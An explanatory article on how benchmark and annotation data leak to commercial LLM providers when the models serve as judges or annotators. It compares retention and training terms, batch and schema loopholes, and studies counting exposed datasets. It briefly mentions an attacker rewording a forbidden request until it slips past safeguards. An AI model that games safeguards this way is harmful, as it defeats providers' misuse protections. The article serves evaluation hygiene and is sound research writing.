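# Data Contamination and Leakage When Commercial Language Models Annotate or Judge, and the Case for Open-Weight Evaluators

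## What an annotator or judge receives, and how test data can become training data

Large language models learn from very large collections of text to predict the next word, and can then carry out written instructions. Researchers give them two jobs that people used to do by hand. An annotator labels texts or other data, for example by marking each of 50,000 newspaper articles as for, against or neutral towards a new tax. A judge scores or compares the answers of other models. The word evaluator covers both. An evaluator often runs on the computers of the company that sells access to it, the provider, so researchers must send the provider every text to be labelled and every answer to be judged.

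Some of what an annotator or judge receives is test data. A test set is a collection of questions or texts whose correct outputs are already known, and a benchmark is a test set with a fixed scoring method. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, divide a benchmark's content into the prompts, the answer keys, the rule for matching an output to its key, and the procedure that combines thousands of item scores into one number. All of this is useful only while the tested models have not seen it.

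Contamination occurs when a developer trains a model on data that is later used to test it. In *Benchmark Contamination*, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) offer the analogy of two students who both score 92% on an exam, one who worked through the questions and one who had the answer key. The score alone doesn't show which student is which. The problem affects well-known tests, including SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to repair. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that every frontier model the company examined could reproduce the human-written reference fix.

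Those bugs came from public code, and the public web is the best-known route into training data. *Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text* (Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues, 2023) describes a second route, in which researchers send test data to a company's model and the company trains on what it receives. *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2024), a survey of papers that had used ChatGPT, calls this indirect data leaking. Exposure, a weaker condition that precedes leaking, means that test or annotation data have reached a provider in readable form, whether or not anyone ever trains on them.

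### Commercial, open-weight and fully open models

How much an evaluator exposes the data it receives depends on where it runs, which depends on what its developer has released. Users can reach a commercial model, such as Anthropic's Claude, only through the provider's website or programming interface (API). Anyone can download the trained parameters, or "weights", of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama, and run it on their own machines. A fully open model also comes with its training data and code. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) gives Pythia, OLMo and the Swiss model Apertus as examples and notes that such models are rare. One company can offer more than one kind of model. OpenAI, for example, sells access to its GPT models and also released two open-weight models in 2025.

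Open weights let evaluators control where their test data go, but don't show what data the model was trained on. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes an experiment on four open-weight base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions. Each model received a few solved examples and one test question, and kept writing after it had answered. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from Baidu, reproduced other items from the same test sets word for word, with their solutions, including 96% of the programming problems in HumanEval. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of them. When the experimenters gave no credit for the recited items, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first place among the four to last. With a fully open model, whose training data are also public, evaluators can search those data for test items, although Jacovi and colleagues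 warn that such searches miss reworded copies.

### A judge prompt and its parts

A judge knows about an item only what the researcher puts into the prompt, so the prompt is also a list of what the provider gets. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early and influential paper on the method, has templates for grading one answer alone, for comparing two, and for comparing two with a reference answer alongside. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Prometheus*, who trained an open-weight judge, settled on four inputs (question, candidate answer, rubric, reference answer) and two outputs (written feedback and a score). Here is an invented prompt on that plan, for an item from a pharmacy examination:

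```
Grade the candidate answer to an examination question.
Compare it with the reference answer and apply the rubric.

QUESTION
A patient who takes warfarin needs an antibiotic, and the
doctor has prescribed metronidazole. What is the danger,
and what should the pharmacist recommend?

CANDIDATE ANSWER
The two drugs together can cause bleeding. The patient
should look out for bruises.

REFERENCE ANSWER
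Metronidazole slows the breakdown of warfarin, so the blood
clots less easily and the patient may bleed. Recommend a
different antibiotic or, if there is none, early clotting
tests and a change of warfarin dose.

RUBRIC
3  bleeding risk, its cause, and a safe plan
2  bleeding risk and either the cause or a safe plan
1  bleeding risk only
0  no bleeding risk, or dangerous advice

Write one sentence of explanation, then the score.
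```

The question is what the tested model was given, and the candidate answer is its response, which should score a 1 here. The reference answer is a correct or exemplary answer, and the rubric lists the grading criteria. Everything except the lines at the top and bottom contains test content.

Not every judge prompt contains all four parts. The prompt in *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) has no rubric beyond a request to consider correctness, completeness and quality, and some versions include a reference answer only where one exists. There is good reason to include one because, as Kim and colleagues explain, it lets the judge compare two texts instead of solving the question. The reference answer therefore helps the grading most, but it is also the part a benchmark's owner would least want exposed.

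Rubrics deserve nearly as much care, because a model that knows the grading rules can satisfy them without being any better at the task. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also covers Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of computer tasks with hidden grading tests. One task asks for a harmony in the style of Bach and gives no vocal ranges, but when Kimi-K3.1-Pro was prompted to list its instructions, it stated all four ranges that the hidden tests check. It stated rules of this sort on 34 of 66 tasks, while the previous Kimi model did so on 6. An automatic judge produced these counts, and the paper treats them as a sign of leakage, not proof. It also doesn't suggest that the rules leaked through a commercial judge.

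An annotator's prompt is simpler. It contains a text, a description of the categories, and perhaps a few texts with their correct labels as worked examples. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) advises researchers to draw these examples only from the development portion of the data, never from the test portion. This advice is mainly meant to prevent an inflated accuracy figure, but following it also avoids sending the test portion's human labels to the model's provider. Balloccu and colleagues call it the worst possible case of leaking when labels are sent with the items, whether as worked examples or as references for grading.

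### A running example, and who sees what

Suppose a research group has written a private benchmark of 2,000 such items and wants to compare 10 models. Every model answers every item and the judge grades each answer once, which makes 20,000 judgments. Providers measure text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If each judgment uses 1,500 tokens of input and 300 of output, the whole job uses 30 million tokens of input and 6 million of output. The input figure allows for real answers and rubrics being longer than the ones above.

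Each reference answer goes out ten times, once with each model's answer, and grading each criterion separately can multiply the requests. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of the AI-written summaries above Google's search results, graded 3,474 summaries of medical information against 41,180 criteria, with a separate request to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for each criterion. The median summary had 12 criteria, so OpenAI received the same question and summary about a dozen times. The rubrics revealed nothing new to OpenAI, because they came from HealthBench, a benchmark OpenAI had published. Grading the running example's 20,000 answers this way would take about 240,000 requests.

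If the tested models and the judge are all commercial, the parts of the benchmark spread as follows.

| Part | Provider of a tested model | Provider of the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Receives it | Receives it |
| Candidate answer | Produces it | Receives it |
| Reference answer | Never receives it | Receives it if the prompt includes one |
| Rubric | Never receives it | Receives it |
| Human labels or scores | Never receives them | Receives those that serve as worked examples |
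| Judge's score and explanation | Never receives them | Produces them |

If the group runs the judge on its own machines, everything in the right-hand column stays on those machines, but the left-hand column doesn't change. A local judge always protects the reference answers, rubrics and labels, but it protects the questions only if the tested models also run locally. If nine tested models are local and one is commercial, all 2,000 questions still reach a company.

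Using an open-weight model keeps test items from an outside provider only if the model runs locally. Many companies offer open-weight models over an API, and a researcher who uses one of these services sends the test items to that company. *ARC Prize Verified*, the ARC Prize Foundation's testing policy for its ARC-AGI puzzle tests, says that when the creator of an open model offers no API, the nonprofit will test the model through another public provider. That provider then receives the test items, even though the model's weights are open.

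Test questions are more useful for training when they come with answers, but withholding the answers only partly protects a benchmark once its questions have been disclosed. Jacovi and colleagues point out that a developer who doesn't know the questions belong to a benchmark may have someone label them again. Balloccu and colleagues add that researchers send test items along with task instructions, and they cite an experiment in which training on such text improved a model even without the correct labels.

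### From sending to contamination: four links

Exposure does damage to a benchmark only if a whole chain holds. The researcher sends the data, the provider keeps them, somebody selects them for training, and somebody then uses the same data to test a model that came out of that training. As probabilities:

P(contaminated test) = P(sent) × P(kept, if sent) × P(selected, if kept) × P(reused, if selected)

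If any factor is zero, the product is zero. The researcher controls the first factor and has considerable influence over the last. The provider controls the middle two, which outsiders can rarely observe.

Using any commercial evaluator means sending it the test items. Truong and colleagues contrast this with school examinations, where candidates remember little of the paper afterwards. A model behind an API receives the full text of the item with each call, and the provider can log it each time. The surest way to prevent this is to send nothing, and people sometimes do choose that. In June 2026, *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* recounts, Anthropic required all users of Claude Fable 5 to accept that it would retain prompts and outputs for 30 days. The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests on the model because it would not share its private questions on those terms.

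Contracts can limit what a provider keeps. Under zero data retention, the provider does not store prompts and outputs after processing them, and the ARC Prize Foundation requires this of every provider it tests. It still calls the set it sends them "semi-private" because it accepts that some leakage may happen over time. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes another 120 tasks, used for the final competition scores, that the foundation does not expose to commercial APIs. Other benchmark builders are less strict. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, withholds its live items and scoring anchors from the public but sends the items to some providers under standard API terms.

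A provider's terms determine whether it may select stored data for training, and these terms differ by company and product. *The Massive Legal Embedding Benchmark (MLEB)* (2025) warned that three of the providers it tested opted some or all API users into training by default. Most providers would presumably prefer to exclude test items, since contaminated scores mislead them too, but they would first have to recognise the items. Balloccu and colleagues doubt that this is feasible at scale when users alter or truncate the items and surround them with instructions.

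Sending an item to the judge repeatedly makes it more likely to enter the training data. Suppose a provider trains on a random 10% of the requests it stores. In the running example, each item is sent ten times, so the chance that none of its requests is selected is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. About 65% of the items, or 1,300 of the 2,000, would therefore enter the training data with their reference answers.

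People tend to forget that sending test items to a judge does harm only if the items are reused. It cannot change the score of a model whose training has already ended, but it can distort the scores of later models tested on the same items. Scale AI, which runs private leaderboards, therefore lists a developer's model by default only if none of that developer's models has received the prompts before, because the developer might have them in its API logs. The ARC Prize Foundation releases a new version of its test roughly every year. Switching to a model from another company is a weaker protection, because developers also train models on other models' outputs, and Jacovi and colleagues count models trained on a contaminated model's outputs as contaminated too.

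Jacovi and colleagues presume contamination wherever it is possible. If the provider doesn't guarantee that it will exclude the data from training, they treat the data as compromised from the first call. This amounts to setting both middle factors to one instead of estimating them. The rule seems right for a benchmark meant to last for years, because nobody can take the items back and nobody outside the provider can check whether it trained on them. For a test that a group will run once and then publish, the last factor is close to zero whatever the provider does, so the presumption would rule out a good judge for very little gain.

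The chain also covers only one kind of contamination. Angulo and colleagues distinguish five, and a private test set prevents only the direct kind, in which the items themselves enter training, and only while the set stays isolated. A local judge does nothing to prevent the other four. The source documents behind the items may already be in the training data. The model may have learned the outcome of an event that an item asks it to predict, or it may be too familiar with the pattern of the questions. An agent with web access may look up the answer during the test.

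### Contamination, confidentiality and repeatability

Discussions of commercial evaluators often run contamination together with two other worries, and the remedies are different.

Confidentiality is about who can read the data. If a hospital has a commercial model label its discharge letters but never uses them to test a model, contamination does not arise. The letters have still left the hospital, even if the provider promises not to train on them. Public film reviews raise no confidentiality concern, but new labels for them could still contaminate a later test. Stoltz and colleagues count control over where data are stored among the benefits of open-weight models, and for the hospital this may be reason enough to choose one, regardless of contamination.

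An evaluation is repeatable if someone can run the same evaluator again and get the same result. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) calls the difficulty of doing this the versioning problem. When a provider retires a model, nobody can replicate the research that relied on it. Stoltz and colleagues cite findings that OpenAI's models may change even within one version. Zero data retention doesn't solve the problem, because a provider that stores no data can still withdraw the judge. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* adds that open weights make stable versions possible without guaranteeing them, because a developer can update an open-weight model or take it down. To keep its evaluation repeatable, the group in the running example would therefore have to save its own copy of the judge's weights, along with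 the prompts.

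## Checking whether the data may be sent, and what the provider may do with them

A group may send data to a commercial evaluator only if it has the right to pass them on, and a contract with the provider cannot give it that right. In the running example, the group can check this in five minutes because it wrote the 2,000 pharmacy items itself and no real patient appears in them. It only has to ask the co-authors and perhaps their employer.

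Data for annotation usually come from somebody else. If interviewees signed a consent form promising that only the research team would read the transcripts, sending them to a provider breaks that promise, even if the provider deletes them within the hour. A newspaper archive or a patient database comes with a licence, which may also restrict sharing. If a text identifies a living person, data-protection law applies as well. European rules, for example, require a legal basis for processing the data and a contract with any company that processes them for the research team.

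Providers leave these checks to the customer. The API terms of the Chinese company DeepSeek (2025), for example, require developers to warrant that they hold every right and permission DeepSeek needs to process what they send.

### A worked case: PhysioNet's rules for hospital records

MIMIC is a family of databases of de-identified patient records from a Boston hospital. It is a good example because PhysioNet, the repository that distributes it, has published guidance on language models twice. Suppose a group wants a commercial model to label each discharge summary by whether the patient lives alone. To get the data, the group has accepted a licence from PhysioNet and promised not to share access with anyone else.

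The first notice, PhysioNet's *Responsible use of MIMIC data with online services like GPT* (2023), applies that promise to language models. Sending records through OpenAI's API or pasting them into ChatGPT counts as sharing access. The notice suggests four services instead: Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service (with an opt-out from human review), Amazon Bedrock, Gemini through Google Cloud, and Anthropic's Claude.

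The second notice, PhysioNet's *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025), endorses no service and strongly recommends a local model. Third-party services must not store the data, and researchers who use one should also check that the company doesn't train on the data and that no human reviews them. PhysioNet warns that a service sold as zero retention may still not comply because of internal logging or caching. Anyone who can't fully verify a service's practices should not use it.

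The second notice is a little confusing because PhysioNet repeats that the agreement prohibits sending the data through APIs, then gives conditions for using them. Presumably PhysioNet thinks a service that stores nothing and shows nothing to anyone has not gained access as the licence defines it. PhysioNet doesn't state this, so a careful group would ask or use a local model.

Some of the strongest models on sale in December 2026 do not meet the conditions. Amazon's cloud company, AWS, rents out other companies' models through Amazon Bedrock, where customers can set retention to "none" to block any model that requires more. Claude Opus 4.8 runs under that setting, but Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 do not. AWS's *Data retention* explains that customers who want the Fable models must let AWS keep prompts and outputs for up to 30 days and allow its staff to review them, unless Anthropic approves an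 exemption.

Buying access to Opus 4.8 directly from Anthropic under a zero-retention agreement comes close to meeting PhysioNet's conditions. But according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company may still keep inputs and outputs for up to two years if its automated safety systems flag them. Discharge summaries describe overdoses, assaults and suicide attempts, so these systems could plausibly flag them by mistake. A model run on the group's own machines would meet all the conditions, and nobody would have to interpret a provider's terms.

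Other licences may rule out even that. A research data agreement on the website of MedBiquitous, a standards body in medical education, forbids the recipient to expose the data to generative AI programs or large language models. This wording may also cover local models. An institution's own subscription doesn't necessarily permit users to send all data either. Mount Sinai, a hospital system and medical school in New York, provides a ChatGPT service but bars its users from sending it protected health information or anything that identifies a person.

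The provider's country can also matter. Atlantic Council's *The US AI health data collision* (2026) describes two American measures that govern flows of personal data abroad, particularly to China: the Justice Department's Data Security Program and the Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act. DeepSeek (2026) states in its privacy policy that it stores personal data in China, and it asks users not to submit health data. An American group with patient records would have to check both measures before calling DeepSeek's API. OpenAI lets approved customers choose a region, but in several, including Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, it commits only to storing the data there and may process them elsewhere.

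### Why retention is not training, and why it still matters

Once a group knows that it may send the data, the provider's terms govern whether the company keeps them and whether it may select any of them for training. These are the two middle steps from exposure to contamination.

A provider can keep a copy of submitted text (retention) without using it to adjust a model's weights (training). Providers keep API traffic mainly to look for misuse, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all state that they don't train on it unless the customer agrees. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) gives the example of an attacker who keeps rewording a forbidden request until one version gets past the safeguards. Each request may look harmless alone, so the company has to store them for a while and compare them.

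Storage by the provider breaks PhysioNet's rules, even if the provider does nothing else with the data. Employees may read text that a safety system has flagged, and the law may require the provider to keep the stored copy past the normal deletion date. A benchmark also remains at risk until the copy is deleted after 30 days. For example, an engineer could copy the wrong logs into a training set, or the company could change its terms.

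No comparable remedy exists after training. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, which covers the consumer versions of Claude, explains that users can withdraw permission to train on their data at any time, but that the data stay in training runs already in progress and in models that have finished training.

With ordinary retention, a benchmark is protected only by the provider's promise not to train on the data it keeps. With zero retention, the provider would have to break two promises to contaminate the benchmark, one not to keep the data and one not to train on them. This is safer, but the second promise adds less protection than an independent safeguard would, because the same company makes both promises and a customer can audit neither. Where a provider makes no promise about training, Jacovi and colleagues' presumption of contamination applies.

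### Current terms, route by route

Terms on training can differ by account type, even for the same model. OpenAI may train on what people type into ChatGPT on individual plans unless they opt out, but *How your data is used to improve model performance* (2026) states that it does not train on data from its API or business products by default. Anthropic asks individual users of Claude to choose whether their data may be used for training. DeepSeek lists training among its purposes for user input, though the blogger cncsmonster, in *Does DeepSeek Train on API Data?*, quotes an opt-out right for users of its website and app. Pasting test items into a chat window, as many researchers once did, is therefore the worst way to submit a benchmark.

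The three American companies don't train on data sent through a paid API by default, and they differ mainly in how long they keep it. Google keeps it longest, storing prompts, context and outputs for 55 days under its *Abuse monitoring* policy. Anthropic's documentation is not quite consistent. The company writes that it retains no prompts or outputs by default, except for its strongest models, but its console labels a 30-day setting "standard". A group without a zero-retention agreement should assume that Anthropic keeps its data for 30 days.

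DeepSeek's API terms don't rule out training on API data, and they set no limit on storage. A clause-by-clause comparison by cncsmonster found that the general terms for the website and app address training openly, while the API terms have no equivalent clause. The omission doesn't prove that DeepSeek trains on API data, and the company discloses little that would settle the question. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* scores the company zero on disclosure about usage data in training.

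Google also has a free API tier. Under the *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), Google uses what people send through unpaid services to develop its products and machine learning, and human reviewers may read it. With an active billing account, the paid tier's data terms apply instead, even though the researcher's code and the model stay the same. Users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom get those terms without paying, so a collaboration between Boston and Berlin could run one script under two sets of terms. OpenAI offers free tokens to customers who agree to share their traffic, as described in *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs*.

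A cloud company that resells a model applies its own terms. AWS does not currently pass prompts to the models' developers. On Google Cloud, customers who want Claude Fable 5 must agree to share their data with Anthropic for abuse monitoring, according to Google Cloud's *Abuse monitoring*. Anthropic says that retained data stay within Google's cloud, so a group that cares about the difference should get an answer in writing. Approvals also don't carry over from the developer to the cloud company. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* warns that a customer with zero retention at OpenAI needs a separate approval to use OpenAI's models on Google Cloud.

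Any company can host an open-weight model and set its own terms. DigitalOcean runs Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek models on its own infrastructure and promises not to store inputs or outputs or train on them. A researcher who wants a DeepSeek model as a judge can therefore avoid DeepSeek's terms without owning hardware, but the host still receives every item.

| Route | Provider and service | Trains by default | Keeps data for | Zero retention |
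|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer chat | OpenAI: ChatGPT | Yes, unless the user opts out | As long as the chat is in the user's history | No |
| Consumer chat | Anthropic: Claude Free, Pro, Max | Only if the user allows it | Up to 5 years if the user allows training, otherwise up to 30 days after deletion | No |
| Consumer chat | DeepSeek: website and app | Yes, with an opt-out | As long as the account exists | No |
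| Paid API | OpenAI | No | Up to 30 days, longer for some features | With approval, on some endpoints |
| Paid API | Anthropic | No | 30 days on the standard setting | By agreement, with limits for the strongest models |
| Paid API | Google: Gemini API | No | 55 days | Not in the API terms |
| Paid API | DeepSeek | No promise either way | No stated limit | Not in the API terms |
| Free API use | Google: unpaid Gemini API | Yes, except in the EEA, Switzerland and the UK | 55 days in abuse logs, no stated limit for other uses | No |
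| Free API use | OpenAI: free tokens for shared traffic | Yes, because the customer opts in | No stated limit | No |
| Cloud resale | AWS: Claude on Bedrock | The model's developer does not receive the data | Nothing for Opus 4.8, up to 30 days for Fable 5 and 5.1 | Yes, and AWS enforces the setting |
| Cloud resale | Google Cloud | No | Up to 90 days for suspicious prompts, up to 30 for all traffic to the strongest partner models | Yes, after several settings and approvals |
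| Host of open-weight models | DigitalOcean | No | Does not store it | Standard |

### Traps for evaluation work

Providers write their terms for ordinary customers, and some of the exceptions fall heavily on people who run judges.

The most tempting offer is OpenAI's, which gives eligible organisations free tokens if they share their inputs and outputs. They get up to 10 million a day on a group of smaller models, such as GPT-5.6 Luna, and up to 1 million on a group of larger ones. For customers in the two lowest usage tiers, the limits are 2.5 million and 250,000. The running example needs 36 million tokens, so a smaller model could judge the whole benchmark free in four days, or in 15 days on a low tier. A larger model would take 36 days at the 1 million limit. In exchange, OpenAI would receive every question, reference answer and rubric, with permission to train on them. This is indirect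 data leaking in Balloccu and colleagues' sense, except that the customer has explicitly agreed to it.

OpenAI also processes up to seven evaluation runs a week at no charge for customers who share them. Sharing is particularly risky for the owner of a private benchmark, because the provider receives the test items identified as an evaluation, with the grading attached, whereas in an ordinary log they are scattered among other traffic and the provider may never recognise them. OpenAI writes that shared data will inform "future evaluation and training of models", and evaluation use can also cause harm. If a developer chooses between candidate models by their scores on a set of items, the winner's later score on those items will be too high, even if no model ever trained on them.

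Only an organisation's owner can switch sharing on, either for the whole organisation or for selected projects. A doctoral student using the laboratory's account may therefore be sharing a benchmark without knowing it, because a professor accepted the offer months earlier. The student can check quickly on the usage dashboard, which lists the free tokens under a "data sharing incentive" label. Zero data retention also prevents this accident, because accounts that have it can't join the scheme.

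Zero retention covers only some endpoints (the separate addresses in an API for different kinds of request). Judging 20,000 answers suits batch processing, in which the customer submits many requests together and collects the results later, usually at a discount. OpenAI lists its batch, file and evaluation endpoints as ineligible for zero retention. A batch of judge prompts stays on OpenAI's servers until somebody deletes it, even if the organisation has zero retention for its other requests.

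Anthropic's zero-retention agreement has the same gap. The company keeps batches for 29 days and uploaded files until they expire or the customer deletes them. Its API accepts batch and file requests from zero-retention customers because Anthropic treats them as a choice to step outside the agreement, but it returns an error to customers with the health-data arrangement. A group that relies on zero retention should therefore send its 20,000 judgments as ordinary single requests and give up the batch discount.

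Rubrics can also leak through output schemas. Many judges return their scores in a fixed format defined by a schema, and it is convenient for researchers to write the criteria into its field descriptions. Anthropic caches the schema for up to 24 hours after its last use, even under zero retention. OpenAI classes it as system data, to which its regional storage commitments don't apply. It is safer to put the rubric in the prompt.

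Trying out a judge prompt by hand carries a similar risk. Anthropic's zero-retention agreement doesn't cover its web console, where a researcher might paste a few real items to see how the judge responds. In OpenAI's equivalent, the Playground, clicking "thumbs down" can share the conversation so far, including uploaded files, if the organisation's owner has enabled feedback. Invented items are good enough for testing a prompt this way.

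A judge that looks up facts also sends test content beyond the model itself. When a customer of the Gemini API turns on Google Search, Google stores the prompts, context and output for 30 days and may use them for debugging. On Google Cloud, Google stores only search queries derived from the prompts and their context, for up to three days, but the customer can't turn this storage off.

Benchmarks that test models for dangerous behaviour contain requests for weapons, malware or abuse, which providers' safety systems look for. A zero-retention agreement may prevent ordinary prompts from being stored, but Anthropic can keep flagged ones for up to two years. Google Cloud likewise keeps logs of suspicious prompts for 90 days, though customers can ask to opt out. Safety benchmarks may therefore be the test sets that providers are most likely to keep and their staff are most likely to read.

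### How the terms have changed

Under its current policy, OpenAI has not trained on API data since 1 March 2023 unless the customer opts in. The policy does not cover data that researchers sent before that date. In March 2024, Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* contained a general licence to use submitted content to improve machine learning, but by May Google had limited this use to its unpaid services.

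Other changes went against the customer. An earlier version of Google Cloud's *Abuse monitoring* page gave a 30-day limit for storing suspicious prompts, and the limit is now 90 days. In 2025 Anthropic began asking individual users for permission to train on their chats and, where they agreed, extended storage from 30 days to five years. According to Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), the change covered new chats and old ones that a user resumed. The terms for API and other commercial customers stayed the same. If someone had pasted test items into Claude the year before and had since agreed to training, resuming that conversation brought it under the new terms.

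The largest change for evaluators came on 9 June 2026, when Anthropic made 30-day data retention compulsory for Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5 and any later models of similar capability (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). The requirement applied even to customers who had zero retention and those who bought through a cloud company. Anthropic promised not to train new models on the data, to use them only for safety, and to log every instance of human access. The ARC Prize Foundation refused to test Fable 5 because of this policy. Businesses also objected. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that Microsoft restricted its internal use of the models, and that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt them.

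OpenAI took the opposite position in August. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), it promised to keep zero retention available and previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. Its automated checks look for patterns across many requests, while the content stays on infrastructure that the customer controls. OpenAI's staff learn what type of violation is suspected but don't see the text.

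Zero retention is conditional, and OpenAI's API documentation lists the exceptions. OpenAI may make a model ineligible for zero retention for particular customers after notifying them in writing. Under Private Retention, it stores the customer's content in encrypted logs and excludes them from human review unless the law requires such review. Under Safety Retention, which it reserves for investigating or preventing severe risks, it may keep flagged content and have people read it. It also keeps images that a classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material, whatever the customer's settings. These exceptions would rarely apply to a benchmark of text questions.

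Anthropic partly retreated about two weeks after OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system much like OpenAI's, in which customers can hold the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts. The company denied ever wanting the retained data for training and offered eligible customers zero retention until the system was ready. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Anthropic described the protection as equivalent to zero retention.

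Willing's headline overstates the policy. Anthropic added Fable 5.2 to *Covered Models*, its list of models under the stricter rules, on 9 November 2026, and 30-day retention remains the default for every model on the list. The zero-retention option covers the Fable models but not Mythos. It is temporary, Anthropic may withdraw it, and it is for customers' "own internal business applications". It is unclear whether a university grading a benchmark qualifies, so the group in the running example would have to apply and wait for an answer before using Fable as its judge.

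All of this happened within five months, a short time compared with the life of most benchmarks. A group that uses a commercial evaluator should save a dated copy of the terms with each run and record the model, endpoint, account type and retention setting. Without that record, people who reuse the test set two years later can't work out what the provider could have done with it.

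## How much test data has reached commercial models

Careful data settings protect only what a group sends from now on. Someone else may have sent the same test set to a provider years earlier, on terms that allowed training. Balloccu and colleagues tried to count how often researchers sent test sets to ChatGPT on such terms in its first year.

### The survey of ChatGPT's first year

A review of paper databases and conference proceedings found 255 papers from late November 2022 to early October 2023. It excluded 43 that were opinion pieces with minimal testing or contained no evaluation. Of the remaining 212 papers, 90 (about 42%) had used ChatGPT through its website, giving OpenAI about 4.7 million samples (single items, such as questions or tweets) from 263 datasets.

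Balloccu and colleagues counted only website use because OpenAI's policy allowed training on ChatGPT conversations but ruled it out for the API. Their figure of 4.7 million therefore measures indirect data leaking and leaves out anything sent through the API, even entire test sets. When a paper had used both routes, they compared its successive drafts to work out which data had gone through the website. They found no sign that any of the researchers whose papers they reviewed had opted out of training.

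Some papers were vague about what data their authors had sent, so the count depends on a few assumptions. If a paper didn't mention sampling, Balloccu and colleagues assumed that its authors had used the whole dataset. If it didn't name a split (the training, development or test portion), they treated the dataset as one piece. Seven papers gave no number of samples, so the researchers wrote to their authors and counted the entire split in the two cases where nobody replied. Eighteen datasets appeared in several papers in different amounts, and the researchers counted only the largest amount for each. Adding the amounts together instead gave virtually the same total.

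Researchers tended to send either very little of a dataset or nearly all of it. The papers exposed over 95% of the dataset or split for 142 datasets, more than half, and less than 5% for 66. The other 57 fell in between. (These counts add up to 265, not 263.) The over-95% group includes the test sets of SemEval 2016 Task 6, a collection of tweets labelled by stance, and SAMSum, a collection of chat conversations with summaries.

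Only about 5.6% of the 4.7 million samples, or roughly 264,000, came from splits that the papers identified as test or development data. Another 0.6% came from training splits, and the remaining 93.8% came from datasets for which the papers named no split. Some samples in this last group were certainly test items, but nobody can tell how many.

The total also works out to an average of about 52,000 samples per paper. Aiyappa, An and colleagues (2023) report in *Can we trust the evaluation on ChatGPT?* that ChatGPT accepted only about 40 queries an hour when they used it by hand in early 2023. At one sample per query, the average paper would have needed almost eight weeks of continuous querying. But Balloccu and colleagues point out that unofficial programs for automating the ChatGPT website appeared soon after its release, and that many of the papers mentioned using them. Even so, the total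 probably comes largely from a few large datasets that they counted whole. The numbers of papers and datasets are more reliable, although the finding that most datasets were almost completely exposed also depends partly on counting datasets whole.

Other gaps make the count too low. It leaves out unpublished experiments, papers that the search missed, nearly all use of other companies' models, and prompts that researchers tried on the website before a formal run through the API. Some API traffic from before OpenAI's March 2023 policy change may also belong in the total.

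ChatGPT was usually the tested model in these papers, not the evaluator. But several papers gave it the labels, either as worked examples in the prompt or as reference answers for scoring outputs. Balloccu and colleagues don't give a number for these papers, but they list four datasets under the evaluation of generated text, all of which the papers had exposed almost completely.

Some researchers had written their own tests, often exams in medicine, law, physics or psychology, and some did not publish the questions. In those cases, OpenAI may be the only other organisation that has them. The group in the running example would have been in this position if it had pasted its pharmacy benchmark into ChatGPT in 2023.

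Most of the 90 papers date from before 1 March 2023, when OpenAI opened an API for ChatGPT. Use of the website then fell quickly, but some researchers were still using it in September, partly because it was free.

The count ends in October 2023, and repeating it for 2026 would be harder. API use alone no longer rules out training on a paper's data, because the terms for Google's unpaid tier and OpenAI's free tokens both permit training on API traffic. A new survey would need each team's account type and sharing setting. Only 62 of the 212 papers reported which model version they used, so most would probably not report these details. Someone with access to the providers' logs could work out a better figure.

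### Whether the exposure raised any scores

Balloccu and colleagues could see what researchers had sent to OpenAI and what the policy allowed, but not what OpenAI selected for training, so they don't show that it trained on any of the samples.

Aiyappa and colleagues looked for an effect on test scores. In December 2022, Zhang, Ding and Jing had tested ChatGPT on stance detection by sending it tweets from SemEval 2016 Task 6 and asking whether each was for, against or neutral towards a target such as Hillary Clinton. OpenAI then updated ChatGPT several times. If OpenAI had used those conversations for training, later versions might do better on the same tweets. The prompts contained no correct labels, but the people who wrote or ranked answers for OpenAI's training could have supplied them unknowingly.

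Aiyappa and colleagues took 860 of the tweets and asked later versions the same question about each. The table gives macro-F scores out of 100, which account for both missed and false labels and are averaged over the "for" and "against" classes.

| Version of ChatGPT | Hillary Clinton | Feminist movement | Legalising abortion | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 or earlier | 78.0 | 72.6 | 59.3 | 70.0 |
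| 30 January 2023 | 86.9 | 80.8 | 68.3 | 78.7 |
| 13 February 2023 | 81.9 | 72.0 | 61.7 | 71.9 |

Scores rose by almost nine points in January, within weeks of the first test, but most of the gain had gone by February, when the score on the feminist movement was slightly lower than at the start. Training on the tweets could explain the rise but not the later fall. Aiyappa and colleagues suggest that the model may have forgotten older material as it was trained on newer material, or that OpenAI had made it more diplomatic.

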